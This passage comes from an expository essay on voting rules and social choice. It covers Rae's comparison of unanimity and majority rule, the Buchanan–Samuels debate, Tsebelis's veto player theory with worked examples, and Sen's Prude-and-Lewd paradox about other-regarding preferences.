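The even odds in the example affect the size of the gap between the two rules, but not their ranking. If each member supports nine proposals in ten, he gets his way 90 per cent of the time under majority rule and 69 per cent under unanimity. If each supports only one in ten, the figures are 90.2 and 90.0 per cent, so giving everyone a veto makes very little difference when members oppose most proposals.

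Other assumptions matter more. Rae treats the members' votes as independent, but he notices that members have a reason to coordinate. If three of the five agree to settle each issue by majority among themselves and then vote together, their chance of getting their way rises from 11 in 16 to 12 in 16. The other two no longer affect the outcome, so their chance drops to one half, below the 0.53 they would have had under unanimity. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the best possible odds to people outside a stable majority.

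Rae also assumes that everyone cares equally about every proposal and that unwanted change is exactly as bad as unwanted stability. He suggests that a conservative would give unwanted change more weight. One can use the same model to calculate how much more weight would justify unanimity.

Suppose imposing a change on a member who opposes it is *w* times as bad as denying it to a member who wants it. If *k* of *n* members support a proposal, adopting it does more good than harm when *k* is greater than *w*(*n* − *k*). The best threshold is two thirds when *w* is 2 and nine tenths when *w* is 9. Unanimity is best only if a change does more harm than good even when just one person opposes it. That requires *w* to be above 4 in a group of five and above 999 in a group of 1,000.

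A preference for stability, even a strong one, therefore supports requiring a qualified majority, but not giving each member of a large group a veto. The exception is a decision that would harm one person far more than anyone else, such as one that takes his house. That is a reason to protect houses, but not to give him a veto over unrelated decisions such as street lighting.

A supermajority threshold may also favour the status quo more in practice than its size suggests. In Rae's model, a two-thirds rule suits people who consider an unwanted change twice as bad as missing out on a change they want. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* examines large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort. In these elections, a two-thirds rule produces the outcomes that would be best if the preferences of voters on the favoured side counted four times as much as everyone else's.

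In his 1975 essay, Rae argued against the idea that unanimity lets people live only under arrangements they have accepted. If two people disagree about whether a road should cross their valley, one of them will live with a result he rejected, whether or not the road is built. Rae also observes that, on a strict reading, the consent rule lets a person refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat even when the money could feed someone else's sick child. A strict believer in consent cannot settle for "all but one" either, because once a group may overrule a single person, its rule differs from majority voting only in degree.

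Existing laws would lose their advantage if everyone could veto them as well as new laws. Rae finds this idea in John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who opposed the federal tariff of 1828 and whose region was losing ground in federal policy. A veto over new laws alone would not have helped him against a tariff already in force. But as Rae reads it, Calhoun's scheme privileges having no law at all. A single objection would end a tariff that a manufacturer depends on, just as a single objection blocks a flood wall that a farmer wants when only new laws need unanimous consent.

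### Cedars and apple trees

Cedar rust is a fungus that lives part of its life on red cedars, which it doesn't harm, and the rest on apple trees, where it damages the leaves and fruit. A 1914 Virginia law allowed the state entomologist to destroy cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners. Some owners sued. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court sided with the state, reasoning that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been no less a choice.

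The economist Warren Samuels wrote about the case in 1971, and Buchanan disputed his account the following year. Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy?* traces their argument. Samuels thought the case showed why unanimity cannot guide a government. The cedar owners would not have consented to the law, nor the apple growers to going without it. Virginia had to let one group harm the other, and a rule that forbids acting without unanimous consent decides in favour of the cedar owners.

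Buchanan replied that Samuels had given up on bargaining too soon. The apple growers might have bought the cedars. If there were too many growers to organise a purchase, the state could have stepped in, but it should have compensated the cedar owners. Buchanan also worried that if a government keeps redefining rights, people will have little reason to make deals over them.

Compensation would have made the law easier on the cedar owners. But as with the factory's smoke, who ought to pay depends on the starting point. If the apple growers had started with a right to rust-free orchards, the cedar owners would have had to pay them.

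The two men continued by letter and published the correspondence (Buchanan and Samuels 1975). Samuels objected that a veto lets privileged people keep their position by refusing to agree to changes, "cementing their mortgage upon the future". He added that the same people can still change other people's lives through markets and private power without asking anyone, since a veto restrains only changes that need a vote.

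Buchanan answered that he would discuss only changes that people could agree on. He said he could write down his own ideas and imagine God imposing them on everybody, as most social scientists did all the time. But he asked what right he and Samuels had to impose their private values. Petach notes that Samuels did not offer a rule to replace unanimity.

### Attacks from other directions

Murray Rothbard, a libertarian who based his politics on natural rights, also thought that unanimity protected the status quo, but for very different reasons from Samuels's. In a 1960 memo on Buchanan and Tullock's manuscript, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent*, he called their rule a "fallacious support for the status quo" because it made coercion look voluntary. Buchanan and Tullock supposed that everyone agrees to the basic rules, and then treated whatever the government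 did under those rules as accepted by everyone.

Rothbard particularly disliked the suggestion that even a thief wants laws against theft because they protect his own property. He argued that a professional thief knows he lives by stealing and would prefer weaker laws. He objected equally to the idea that rich people favour redistributive taxes as insurance against becoming poor, and to calling 80 per cent agreement "relative unanimity".

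This is a good objection to consent that a theorist only assumes, but it doesn't apply to actual vetoes. If everyone really had to agree, the thief could refuse, and so could Rothbard. Samuels feared that the rule would stop the state from correcting an unjust order, while Rothbard feared that it would justify whatever the state was already doing. In both cases, an arrangement that nobody had voted for was treated as if everyone had voted for it.

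The political scientist Anthony McGann, whom Munger and Vanberg quote among the critics, disputes the main argument for high thresholds. He argues that minorities are safer under majority rule because majorities are unstable.

Suppose A, B and C divide 10 units by majority vote, and A and B agree on (5, 5, 0). C can then offer B 6 units and keep 4. A, who would get nothing, can respond by making C a better offer. Some majority can always overturn the current division, so no party has to stay at zero for long, and the parties have a reason to include everyone from the start. If unanimity applies once (5, 5, 0) is in force, C stays at 0 forever, since anything C gains has to come from A or B, who can veto the change.

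Thresholds between simple majority and unanimity can be even worse for a small group. McGann describes eight voters in camps of 3, 3 and 2, each wanting something different. If a proposal needs five votes, any two camps can pass it, so the smallest camp is as useful a partner as the others. If it needs six, only the two larger camps together can pass it, and they don't need the smallest. If it needs seven, every camp has a veto, so the smallest regains influence, but any compromise between the three positions becomes almost impossible to change.

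McGann also points to countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden, whose parliaments combine majority voting with proportional representation and are not especially unstable. In the United States, senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a bill, to obstruct civil rights legislation.

His argument works only if the majority will deal with the minority and C can reverse the decision later. C can split A and B because B will take 6 units from anyone. If A and B share a religion and despise C's, B may refuse any offer from C, and shifting coalitions then do not protect C. If A and B use their majority to sell the land and spend the money, a better offer next year will not bring it back. In both cases a veto protects C better, provided C has something worth protecting at the start.

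### The case for starting from where people are

Buchanan's defenders begin with his distinction between choosing the rules and governing under them. Georg Vanberg uses it in The Monkey Cage's *Was Nobel Laureate James Buchanan really opposed to democracy?* (2017) to answer the accusation that Buchanan would have paralysed government. But changing the basic rules still requires everyone's consent, so the constitution in force has the same advantage that an ordinary law would have had under a unanimity rule.

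Munger and Vanberg's main reply is that a critic who says a minority is blocking change illegitimately must have some idea of what a legitimate arrangement looks like, and they ask what decides this if agreement doesn't. Buchanan doubted that anyone could answer. He thought that outsiders cannot observe people's preferences, and that preferences take shape only when a person chooses, so an economist has nothing to observe until the person has been asked and has answered. Without agreement, a reformer has only his own values and the power to impose them.

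This is a serious challenge, and many people who complain about the status quo do assume, without saying so, that their preferred distribution is the fair one. But the challenge applies to Buchanan's position too. The people who live under the status quo didn't agree to it in the sense he requires for changing it. If only agreement can make an arrangement legitimate, the existing one has no better claim than the alternatives. To justify keeping it when people disagree, Buchanan needs a standard independent of agreement, which he says nobody has.

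The critic doesn't need a full theory of justice to point out that C, who must stay at 1 because A objects to Y, is living under an arrangement C rejects, just as A would be if the others adopted Y. Samuels made a related point when he called Buchanan's test one value judgement among many.

Munger and Vanberg also mention a milder reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't necessary. Changes without full agreement would fall outside what his economics can assess. On that reading, he doesn't forbid anyone to overturn the status quo, so he gives it no unfair privilege, but he also doesn't give anyone a veto over changes.

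Another defence of unanimity is that people can leave, which makes a neighbour's veto less of a burden. But as Munger and Vanberg acknowledge, the option to leave also makes majority rule less of a burden, so it does not favour unanimity in particular. It also does not help with decisions whose effects would follow people wherever they went.

Some vetoes exist because a constitution would not have been possible without them. The political scientist Barry Weingast distinguishes between limits on government that everyone values, such as freedom of assembly, and limits that tilt decisions towards particular groups. Limits of the second kind often enter a constitution because those groups would otherwise refuse to join, and everyone else accepts them to get a democracy at all. That bargain may have been wise when it was made, but later generations are still subject to the veto and may no longer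 face the danger that justified it.

Only the charge about people survives these replies, though it covers less than critics sometimes claim. Unanimity is formally impartial, since A and C have the same veto, but at S, A can use it to keep 6 and C can use it to keep 1. C would have little to complain about if the next issue were likely to reverse their positions. But if the same people come out ahead on issue after issue because of an arrangement nobody ever agreed to, equal vetoes preserve their advantage.

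Reliance and predictability can justify part of the status quo's advantage. In many cases they justify requiring a large qualified majority, but they rarely justify letting one person in a thousand block a change that everyone else wants. Whether A was entitled to the 6 is a separate question, which neither the voting rule nor the theorems about it can answer.

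## How much can change when several parties hold a veto?

In the example of A, B and C, A can keep its 6 units until someone offers it something better. Whether such an offer exists depends on how many parties hold a veto and how far apart their preferences are. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a geometric theory of this in the 1990s. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker who must agree before the status quo can change.

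*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares governments with very different institutions. A new law in Greece needs only a vote in parliament. In the United States it needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. A party can also be a veto player if a coalition depends on it. Tsebelis quotes a Danish party leader who said of his time in a coalition, "We could stop everything we did not like," and every member has this power under a unanimity rule.

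### Preferred points and circles

Suppose towns A and B share a lake, and both must agree before anyone changes its level. The lake stands at 12 metres. A prefers 6 and B prefers 8, and each wants the level as close to its preference as possible. A would accept anything from 0 to 12, and B anything from 4 to 12. Both would accept any level from 4 to 12, so that range is the winset, the set of proposals that could replace the status quo.

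Now a third town, C, gets a veto. It would like 10 metres and accepts only 8 to 12, so the winset shrinks by half. C's preferred level is the closest to the current one, so C limits what the other two can get. A fourth town that wanted 7 metres would not shrink the winset further, since it would accept anything from 2 to 12. If the lake already stood at 7, A would want to lower it while B and C wanted to raise it, so the three could not agree on any change.

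If the towns must also decide how many motorboats to allow, each town's preferred outcome is a point on a graph, with the water level on one axis and the number of boats on the other. Tsebelis assumes that a town prefers whichever proposal is nearer to its own point. The circle centered on A's point that passes through the status quo therefore contains everything A prefers to the status quo. The winset is the area where all the veto players' circles overlap.

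Suppose A's and B's preferred points are each 10 units from the status quo. The table shows how much of the area acceptable to A is also acceptable to B.

| Distance between the two preferred points | Share of A's circle that B also accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 0% |

Both towns are equally dissatisfied in every row. At a distance of 20, the status quo lies halfway between them, so any move towards one town increases the distance to the other.

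### Why a player in the middle adds nothing

The fourth town made no difference because its preferences lay between those of the others. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" and proves that the same result holds for any number of issues.

The points nearer to a proposal X than to the status quo fill the half of the map on X's side of the line midway between the two. If A and B both prefer X, their preferred points are both in that half, and so is every point on the straight segment between them. A town whose preferred point lies on that segment will therefore accept any change that A and B both accept. Likewise, a town whose preferred point lies inside the triangle formed by three veto players' points will accept any change that all three accept.

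The same reasoning shows which arrangements a unanimous vote cannot change. If the status quo lies inside the triangle, the three towns cannot all prefer another point X. If they did, every point in the triangle would be nearer to X than to the status quo, including the status quo itself, which is impossible. If the status quo lies outside the triangle, moving it slightly towards the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three towns, so they can all accept the change.

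Every point inside the region spanned by the veto players' preferred points is therefore Pareto-optimal. Unanimity cannot select among these points, so whichever one is already in force stays in force. Adding a veto player whose preferred point lies far from everyone else's enlarges the region, which may then include a status quo that the others could have agreed to change.

People with equal veto power can also have unequal influence. If 1,000 people with different preferences decide a single issue by unanimity, only the two with the most extreme preferences affect the outcome, because at least one of them would veto any change that any of the other 998 would veto.

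Tsebelis takes no side on whether this stability is desirable. He considers it obvious that people's preference for stability or change depends on whether they like the status quo, and he is surprised by how often writers overlook this.

### Parliaments, absentees and hidden thresholds

A parliament that decides by majority is one collective veto player. Tsebelis imagines one with five equally large parties, any three of which can pass a law. Its winset contains everything that at least three parties prefer to the status quo. If parties 1, 2 and 3 form a stable coalition and vote only together, each of them acquires a veto even though the voting rule is still simple majority, and the winset shrinks to what all three prefer to the status quo.

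When policy involves several issues, there is almost always some alternative that a simple majority prefers to the status quo, but there may be none that a qualified majority prefers. Tsebelis attributes the wave of single-market laws after 1987 to the European countries' move from unanimity to qualified majority voting.

Thresholds can also rise without anyone changing the rules. If a proposal needs the votes of more than half of all members of a parliament and a third of them are absent, it needs more than three quarters of those present. In a parliament of six equal parties, four must support a law. If one party opposes everything, four of the remaining five must support it. Some governments of the French Fourth Republic (1946–1958) raised their own threshold in this way by announcing that they would not count Communist votes in their favour.

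The filibuster also raises the threshold in the American Senate, because it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end a debate. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no fewer important laws in periods when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Even when one party controlled both, the minority party could usually block major bills in the Senate.

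### The power of the proposal

If the winset contains many possible changes, someone has to pick one. Suppose only A and B have a veto over the lake, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A will propose 6 metres. B prefers 8, but 6 is closer to 8 than 12 is, so it accepts. If B makes the offer instead, it proposes 8 and A accepts. Whichever town makes the offer gets the level it prefers.

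C's veto reduces this advantage. The best acceptable offer for both A and B is now 8 metres, which leaves C no worse off than at 12, while C can propose 10. If the lake stood at 10.5, C would accept only 9.5 to 10.5, and it would hardly matter who made the offer. The power to propose matters most when the status quo is bad for everybody, because all the parties then have much to gain and the proposer decides how to divide the gains.

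Tsebelis argues that for this reason American presidents have less influence over legislation than their title suggests. Congress writes the bill, and the president can generally only sign or veto it. When Hillary Clinton presented a draft of her husband's health care reform, congressional committees considered so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. In parliamentary systems the government usually controls the wording, so he finds that governments there have more influence over laws than parliaments do.

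A politician who can call a referendum may bypass the other veto players, since only the voters then have to prefer the proposal to the status quo. The politician has to judge correctly what the voters want, which Charles de Gaulle failed to do in the referendum he lost in 1969.

Someone who can change the status quo without a vote has an even greater advantage. If a court interprets an old law in a new way, and the result lies inside the region spanned by the veto players' preferred points, the legislature cannot reverse the decision, because any alternative would be worse for at least one veto player. Tsebelis thinks this helped the US Supreme Court end school segregation and establish a right to abortion, although he adds that rulings based on the constitution are even harder to overrule.

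Presidents can do something similar by decree. *Veto players in presidential regimes* (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga, 2009) describes a president whose decrees take effect immediately and whose vetoes stand unless two thirds of the legislature override them. Legislators can reject a decree by simple majority, but the president can veto the rejection and keep his policy with the support of only a little over a third of them. Because the decree is already in effect, the vetoes that protected the old status quo now protect the president's policy.

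### How likely is it that everyone can agree?

A unanimous change is possible only if the status quo lies outside the region spanned by the parties' preferred points. J. G. Wendel proved a theorem in 1962 that gives the probability of this under the strong assumption that the points are independent and that each is as likely to lie in any given direction from the status quo as in the opposite direction.

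With one issue, the status quo can change only if all the parties want to move it in the same direction. Each other party has a one-half chance of agreeing with the first, so the probability that three parties all agree is ½ × ½, or 25 per cent.

With two issues, a change can win unanimous support only if all the parties lie on one side of some straight line through the status quo. A line can be drawn from each party's point through the status quo to the other side. By assumption, the party is equally likely to be at either end of its line, so three parties have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely arrangements. As a dividing line turns a full circle around the status quo, the set of ends on its left changes six times, twice for each party, which produces six different sets. All three parties are therefore on one side in 6 of the 8 arrangements, a probability of 75 per cent. For ten parties, the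 figure is 20 of 1,024 arrangements, or about 2 per cent.

For *N* parties and *d* issues, Wendel's formula is

P = 2^−(*N*−1) × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1)],

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For ten parties and five issues, the bracket is 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256. Dividing by 2⁹ = 512 gives 50 per cent.

| Parties | One issue | Two issues | Five issues | Ten issues |
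|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.004% | 1% | 50% |

More parties make agreement less likely, and more issues make it more likely, because each party has more opportunities to give way on one issue in return for another. The chance of agreement is one half when there are half as many issues as parties, and agreement is certain when there are as many issues as parties. Ten parties can find ten issues to negotiate, but a group of 1,000 people would need 500 independent issues for an even chance.

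Because the issues are assumed to be independent, taxes, schools, housing and policing count as one issue if people disagree about all four in the same way. The assumption also places the status quo in the middle of the range of opinion. If everyone considers an arrangement out of date in the same way, they are much more likely to agree on a change than the table suggests.

The table also applies only to parties who have not yet bargained. Once they have taken every gain they can all accept, the status quo lies on or inside the region, and the probability of another unanimous change is zero until their wishes or circumstances change. The theorem shows only that some improvement exists. It may be tiny, and the parties may fail to reach it because they hold out for more.

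### Why packages matter

The extra issues help only if the parties can vote on them together. Suppose ten parties vote on five issues separately. They can change an issue only if all ten want to move it in the same direction, which has a probability of 1 in 512. The chance that they can change at least one of the five is therefore at most about 1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they vote on all five as a package. A package, like Wicksell's single vote on spending and taxes, lets the parties trade one issue against another.

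Giving a veto player more precise powers can therefore make agreement harder. Some presidents may veto individual parts of a bill and sign the rest. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga show that this power shrinks the area a president will accept from a circle around his preferred point to a rectangle inside it, with the status quo at one corner. He no longer accepts a package that gives him a lot on one issue in return for a small concession on another, because he can strike out the part he dislikes. The rectangle covers at most 64 per cent of the circle, and far less if the status quo is already close to what he wants on one of the issues.

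The circles assume that each party cares equally about every issue and that the parties cannot pay each other. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) treats this assumption as essential to the theory and notes that, without it, even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things.

Suppose A wants the lake 10 units higher and 10 more boats, and B wants it 10 units lower and 10 fewer boats. The status quo lies halfway between their wishes, so if both care equally about the two issues, they cannot agree on any change. But if A cares nine times as much about the water level as about the boats, and B the reverse, they can agree to raise the lake by 8 units and remove 8 boats. If each town's dissatisfaction is the squared gap on each issue times the issue's weight, added across both issues, A's falls from 9 × 10² + 10² = 1,000 to 9 × 2² + 18² =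 360, and B's falls by the same amount.

Parties that disagree on every issue may still reach a unanimous bargain. Two parties have the least to trade when they want opposite things and have the same priorities.

### What happened when researchers counted laws

Researchers cannot observe a winset, so they have looked for its effects on legislation and budgets. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) examined laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer produced more, as did those that differed more from their predecessors.

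*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reviews later work, which gave mixed results. Tsebelis and Eric Chang found that greater distances between veto players led to smaller shifts in the budgets of 19 rich countries between 1973 and 1990. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* found that veto players limited ministers' ability to pursue their parties' aims, using data on unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries from 1973 to 2000. But in Ireland between 1949 and 2000, ideological distance had only a marginal effect on the number of significant bills, and a study of 17 democracies found no support for the theory in their decisions to ratify 52 international labour conventions.

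Tsebelis predicted that many veto players would preserve whatever pattern already existed, while some economists had argued that they cause deficits because they cannot coordinate. Studies of deficits and inflation help to distinguish between these theories. Tsebelis cites work by Robert Franzese showing that countries with many veto players kept their existing patterns, with high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman found the same for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems, which have more veto players, kept inflation low in rich countries and high in developing ones.

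Angelova and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset of about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 West European countries over roughly 20 years. Their coders recorded each concrete measure, such as a five-day waiting period for unemployment benefits, from more than 1,000 country reports. Governments introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when their views differed more from those of recent governments. When all types of government were analysed together, ideological distance within the government had no clear effect.

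It did reduce reforms in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which every party's votes are needed for a majority. Larger coalitions can pass a law without one of their partners, and the parties in a minority government can agree on a law and still lose the vote. So the theory did best where every governing party had a real veto and no other party's consent was needed, which is also the case closest to a unanimity rule. However, the result comes from counting reforms, and a small winset more directly limits how far a policy can move than how often a government can adjust it.

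### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

Ganghof thinks the theory's basic idea, that people with a veto use it against proposals they dislike, is common sense. It is hard, though, to identify those people and what they want without working backwards from the result. One researcher studying pension reform found that the powerful British government had made large concessions, although under the theory it had little reason to. He then treated the British executive as several separate players, which made the theory fit again. Researchers who can choose the players afterwards can explain almost any result.

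Ganghof also doubts that Tsebelis's labour study tested the theory. The most divided governments produced on average only about one law fewer than single-party governments, and this relationship was no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time. Tsebelis measured what parties wanted mainly by experts' left-right rankings, which are a poor guide to a party's position on overtime or night work. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the rankings and kept the theory, in which case the test's success is weak evidence for the theory too.

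Parties may also refuse changes that they prefer to the status quo. An opposition party can lose votes by helping the government succeed, so it may demand a larger improvement before it agrees. Suppose B in the lake example accepts a new level only if it closes at least 60 per cent of the gap between its preferred 8 metres and the current 12. B then rejects any level more than 1.6 metres from 8. It refuses A's offer of 6 metres, although it would rather have 6 than 12, and A must offer at least 6.4. Small coalition partners may do the opposite and accept a slight loss to stay in government. Counting each of these parties as one veto player hides this difference.

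Preferences can also change. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, many other rich countries followed. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that countries with a single veto player made larger cuts, and Tsebelis sees this as evidence for his theory. He mentions that even the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand cut taxes on high incomes, although they did not favour such cuts in principle.

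Ganghof's explanation for the cuts is that finance ministers on both left and right had come to believe that high tax rates no longer achieved what they wanted. But if opinions converged between countries, they probably also converged among the veto players within each country, so the number of vetoes should not have mattered. He reports evidence that it did not. In Australia, for example, the government passed the cuts even though the Senate could have rejected them.

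## What happens to mutual gains when people care how others live?

So far A, B and C have cared only about what they get themselves. Suppose B also has an other-regarding preference, a preference about how other people live or fare. Moving from S = (6, 3, 1) to X = (7, 4, 2) would give each person one more unit, but C would gamble with the extra unit. B thinks gambling is wrong, and knowing about it lowers the value of X to B by 2. B now values X at 4 − 2 = 2 and S at 3, so B blocks a change that would have made everyone richer.

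Economists and philosophers have concluded from cases like this that once preferences about other people's lives count, almost any change will leave someone worse off by their own judgment. Nearly every state is then Pareto-optimal, and hardly any unanimous improvements remain.

In an extreme case, one person's objections to how others live can eliminate every mutual gain. Ten neighbours can each paint their house either in a bright colour they love or in grey, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible streets. If each neighbour cares only about his own house, only the street with ten bright houses is Pareto-optimal. If an eleventh neighbour arrives who finds bright houses vulgar and minds every one, all 1,024 streets become Pareto-optimal. Any change either turns at least one bright house grey, which its owner minds, or only turns grey houses bright, which the eleventh neighbour minds. Even the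 street where ten people live in grey houses they dislike is Pareto-optimal.

The example assumes that nobody can pay anyone else and that the eleventh neighbour's taste conflicts with everyone else's. If he loved bright houses, there would still be just one Pareto-optimal street. Other-regarding preferences remove mutual gains only when they conflict with what other people want for themselves.

Large groups need no such determined objector if their members' opinions vary enough. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, cite a formula by O'Neill for *n* people who each rank *m* options, when every ranking is equally likely. The expected number of Pareto-optimal options is

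C(*m*, 1) − C(*m*, 2)/2^(*n*−1) + C(*m*, 3)/3^(*n*−1) − … ± 1/*m*^(*n*−1).

With ten options, this gives 2.9 for two people, 5.1 for three, 8.1 for five and 9.9 for ten.

The formula assumes that nobody is indifferent between any two options. People who care only about their own lives are indifferent between options that differ only in how someone else lives, so they don't block a change from one to the other. People who care how others live may prefer one of those options, and so can block a change to the other.

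Real rankings are not random, though. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues compared the formula with people's actual preferences about sushi, university courses, books, films, and plans for holidays, parties and a symposium. In every case but the symposium, the share of Pareto-optimal options grew more slowly than the formula predicts, because people's tastes overlap. The study did not cover moral opinions, which may overlap less.

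Under a unanimity rule, even rare objections can be enough to block a change. Suppose a change would make all 1,000 members of a group richer, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of disapproving strongly enough to veto it. The chance that nobody vetoes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

One might reply that C's gambling is none of B's business. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that protecting even a very small personal sphere can conflict with the Pareto principle. He argued that society should let you have pink walls even if most people would prefer white, and let you sleep on your back or your belly as you please. He formalised liberty in "an extremely weak form", under which at least two people must each have one pair of options that society ranks as they do.

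Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book (*p*), Lewd reads it (*l*) or nobody does (*n*). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, so he ranks the options *n*, *p*, *l*. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to read it, so he ranks them *p*, *l*, *n*. A retelling in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) attributes Lewd's ranking to his desire to corrupt Prude.

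Society now has to rank the options:

- The only difference between *l* and *n* is whether Lewd reads, so his preference decides and *l* ranks above *n*.
- The only difference between *n* and *p* is whether Prude reads, so his preference decides and *n* ranks above *p*.
- Both prefer *p* to *l*, so by the Pareto principle *p* ranks above *l*.

Society ranks *l* above *n*, *n* above *p*, and *p* above *l*, so whichever option it chooses, it ranks another one higher.

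Sen proved that this can happen however the two protected pairs are chosen. If both people have the same pair, they may disagree about it. If the pairs share one option, the same example works with the options renamed. If they share none, let the first person decide between *w* and *x* and the second between *y* and *z*. Suppose the first ranks the options *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Then *w* ranks above *x* by the first person's right, *y* ranks above *z* by the second's, and both people prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so the ranking is again a circle. So no method that accepts every possible set of preferences can respect both the Pareto principle and these minimal rights and always identify a best option.

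A unanimity rule avoids the circle because it starts from a status quo. If the book starts out unread, Prude vetoes both alternatives, so Lewd never gets to read it. If Lewd starts out with the book, he vetoes throwing it away, but both accept a deal in which Prude reads it. If Prude starts out reading it, Lewd vetoes any change. The result depends on whether Lewd was free to read the book at the start.

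The same applies to the walls. One neighbour can forever block the repeal of a law requiring white walls, just as one person who wants pink walls can block the adoption of such a law where none exists. A veto protects personal freedom only if that freedom is already part of the status quo.

### Rights that people can give up

Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will read the book instead, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude would give up his right if Lewd gave up his. Prude would then read the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

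*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two men's choices in Sen's example aren't independent, since at most one of them can read the book. But the conflict remains if each has his own copy. Suppose Prude loses 1 by reading and 3 if Lewd reads, while Lewd gains 1 by reading and 3 if Prude reads.

| Who reads | Value to Prude | Value to Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
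| Only Prude | −1 | 3 |
| Only Lewd | −3 | 1 |
| Both | −4 | 4 |

Whatever the other does, Prude does better by not reading and Lewd does better by reading. Without an agreement they end up at (−3, 1), although both would prefer (−1, 3). A contract can get them there, but once Prude has read his copy, Lewd would gain 1 by secretly reading his own. Enforcing the contract would therefore require someone to check what Lewd reads at home, which seems inconsistent with defending it on grounds of liberty.

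Gibbard's solution takes people's preferences as they are, including meddlesome ones. But people can only trade the rights they already have, so someone must first decide who holds which rights, and a unanimity rule cannot settle that.

### Preferences that don't count

Other writers would leave some preferences out. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others get. His example in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) is a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, and their votes count, each swimmer's interest counts more than once. Dworkin objects to this double counting whether the external preferences are kind or hostile.

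Robert Goodin argued in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that society may filter preferences before it adds them up. People often censor their own wishes when they have to defend them in public. And if we count people's preferences out of respect for them, it is hard to see why that respect would require us to count a wish to humiliate someone else.

Mori (2026) formalizes this approach in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*. Mori treats each person's concern for his own outcomes as separate from his concern for other people's, and requires society to defer to a person whenever two gambles differ only in that person's own prospects. A seat-belt law can violate this condition even if society and the passenger both want to avoid injury, because society may be more cautious than the passenger. Mori proves that a society that meets the condition and handles risk consistently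 must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's concerns for themselves. Their concerns about others can affect only the weights.

In the case of the two copies of the book, only Prude's loss of 1 from reading and Lewd's gain of 1 count. A society that counts only these prefers that only Lewd reads, whatever the weights, even though both men would rather have only Prude read. Mori accepts this result and gives up the Pareto principle.

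*The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025) keeps the Pareto principle and reaches the opposite result. It finds that society's ranking must then closely follow people's ethical views, and if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the ranking must be too. This could happen in a large population because small objections add up. If an owner values his pink wall at 10 and each of 1,000 neighbours puts their dislike of it at 0.02, their total disapproval is 20, which outweighs the owner's 10.

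Filtering is hard to put into practice under a unanimity rule. An economist can delete B's loss of 2 and declare X an improvement, but B can still veto X, and a ballot doesn't show whether the voter feared for his income or disapproved of his neighbour. The group can exclude objections based on disapproval only by taking some subjects off the agenda before anyone votes. Tuzet, in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, decides which subjects to exclude using John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. But people disagree about what counts as harm, and B might reply that C's gambling harms C's children.

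The filter would also exclude preferences that few people want excluded. *What is the general welfare* observes that economists' concept of utility sets no limits on what a person may want. Other-regarding preferences can include a desire for justice for everyone or a desire to discriminate against a minority. Ignoring all of them would mean ignoring objections to someone else's enslavement, and ignoring only the bad ones would require someone to decide which are bad. Either way, people would no longer be the only judges of their own welfare, which was the main attraction of the Pareto criterion.

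There would be no need to filter preferences if people wanted for others what those others want for themselves. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) calls such people nonpaternalistic and looks for conditions under which the liberal principle and unanimity give the same verdict. But *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* doubts that assuming awkward preferences away easily avoids the problem, at least for Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which faces a version of the same paradox.

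### Sympathy

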